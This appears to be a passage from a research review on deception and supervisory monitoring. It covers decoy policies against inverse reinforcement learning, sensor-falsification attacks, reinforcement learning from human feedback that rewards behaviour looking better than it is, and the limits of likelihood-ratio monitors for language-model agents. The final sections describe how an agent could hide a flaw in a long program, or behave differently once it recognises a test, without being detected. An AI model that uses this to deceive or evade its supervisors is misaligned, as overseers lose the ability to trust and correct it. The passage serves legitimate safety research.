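An agent can be deceptive by misleading an observer about its goal or by violating its supervisor's reference policy, and it can do either without the other. A cash truck driver who takes a misleading detour on the employer's instructions fools a robber guessing the destination but still obeys the employer. A driver who reaches the right destination by a forbidden road violates the reference policy without misleading the robber about the goal.

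An observer may also try to infer the agent's whole reward function, the numerical objective the agent maximizes. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by finding rewards that would explain the agent's behaviour. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, design policies that mislead an adversary who uses this method. They distinguish diversionary deception, which leads the adversary to any false conclusion, from targeted deception, which leads to a particular one.

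The test case has one real agent and several decoys. Diversionary deception could make the most important agent look the least important while retaining 98.83 per cent of the reward available without deception. Targeted deception could make any chosen decoy look the most important while retaining 99.25 per cent of that reward.

That is a much better trade-off than the San Francisco patrol had, since ten trips would nearly always expose the patrol. This may be partly because the adversary here has no reference policy, and so no record of normal behaviour to compare with. But the deceiver's success also depends on a guess about what the adversary expects. A path that fools an observer who expects efficiency may not fool one who expects detours, whereas the Bretagnolle–Huber bound holds whatever test a supervisor uses.

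### False readings

Under sensor deception, a supervisor with a partial view can no longer trust even what it sees. In *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*, Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen consider an attacker who alters a robot's sensor readings, within a limited budget, to lead the robot to a decoy goal. The robot is the victim, since it follows its own controller faithfully but acts on false information.

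Research on discrete-event systems includes a related attack on the supervisor. These systems change state through separate events, such as a valve opening or a train entering a section of track, and the supervisor prevents dangerous sequences by disabling certain events. An attacker who inserts, deletes or changes sensor readings can make the supervisor permit an event it should have blocked.

The usual defence is a supervisor that keeps the system out of every unsafe state under any falsification in a stated set. This guarantee is logical, so it has no false-alarm rate and doesn't become stronger with more runs, but it doesn't cover attacks outside the set.

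A likelihood-ratio test cannot substitute for this guarantee. An attacker who controls every reading could replay the record of an honest run, and the record would then be equally likely under both hypotheses, however the system had behaved. The test needs at least one source of information that the attacker cannot control.

### AI systems with human evaluators

AI researchers have also studied supervisors who see only part of a situation, but usually without a reference policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback when the people giving feedback see only part of the environment. In this method, people judge an AI system's behaviour and training favours the behaviour they prefer.

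The main theorem compares a policy that is optimal for the human feedback with one that is optimal for what the human wants. Under the first policy, the human overestimates the system's behaviour more, underestimates it less, or both. Training on partly informed judgments is enough to favour behaviour that looks better than it is, even if the system has no separate goal like the drone operator's wish to save the battery.

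In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study an AI assistant that is trying to help a human when both may have only partial observations. They prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the human is also acting optimally. So a supervisor who catches an assistant blocking a camera has reason to investigate, but cannot conclude from the interference alone that the assistant has a hostile goal.

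Both problems differ from the supervisory one because the human is evaluating or cooperating with the system and has not given it a policy whose probabilities can serve as a benchmark. In the robotics literature, Puthumanaillam and colleagues review supervisory work based on KL divergence alongside safety research on deception by learning agents, but they do not suggest that either influenced the other.

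### From robots to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by writing text, running commands or using other software. The four inputs that the supervisory theory requires are harder to obtain for such an agent than for a robot.

| Input | Robot | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the environment | Often a map or a physics simulator | Possible for a closed test environment, but missing for the open internet and the people on it |
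| Reference policy | A controller with known probabilities, or a record of normal behaviour | Usually written instructions, which give no probabilities |
| Harmful goal | Often a place or condition that a sensor can check | Many possibilities, from leaking data to hiding a flaw in a program |
| Comparable runs | Routine for patrols and deliveries | Cheap in tests, but tasks in ordinary use vary widely |

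A supervisor could try using a second, trusted language model as the missing reference policy. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so the supervisor could calculate how likely the trusted model would be to write the agent's text. With access to the agent's own probabilities, the supervisor could also compute a likelihood ratio.

But the ratio would respond to any difference between the two models, including harmless ones. If an honest agent's style differed from the trusted model's by 0.01 nats per word, the expected evidence of deviation would reach 4.6 nats after 460 words, a likelihood ratio of about 100. The false-alarm guarantees described earlier do not cover this agent, because they hold only when an honest agent follows the reference policy exactly.

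The same problem arises with robots on a smaller scale, since no real driver exactly matches the average San Francisco driver used by Karabag and colleagues. But the patrol produces at least 0.85 nats of evidence per trip, which would outweigh a small error in the reference policy. When a language-model agent hides one flaw in a long program, the flaw may produce much less evidence than the agent's harmless habits do.

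The supervisor also can no longer prove conclusively from an agent's outputs that it is deceptive. Unless its designers exclude some words, a language model gives every text a positive probability, so an honest agent could have produced any output.

Supervising a language model is easier in two respects. The supervisor can usually record every command the agent issues, whereas the supervisor in the original theory sees only the resulting states. A developer can also restart the program from the same point a thousand times, which would be slow and expensive with a boat or a drone. However, the tests assume that the agent keeps to one policy. If it can recognize a test and behaves differently there, honest-looking runs are evidence only of how it acts in tests.
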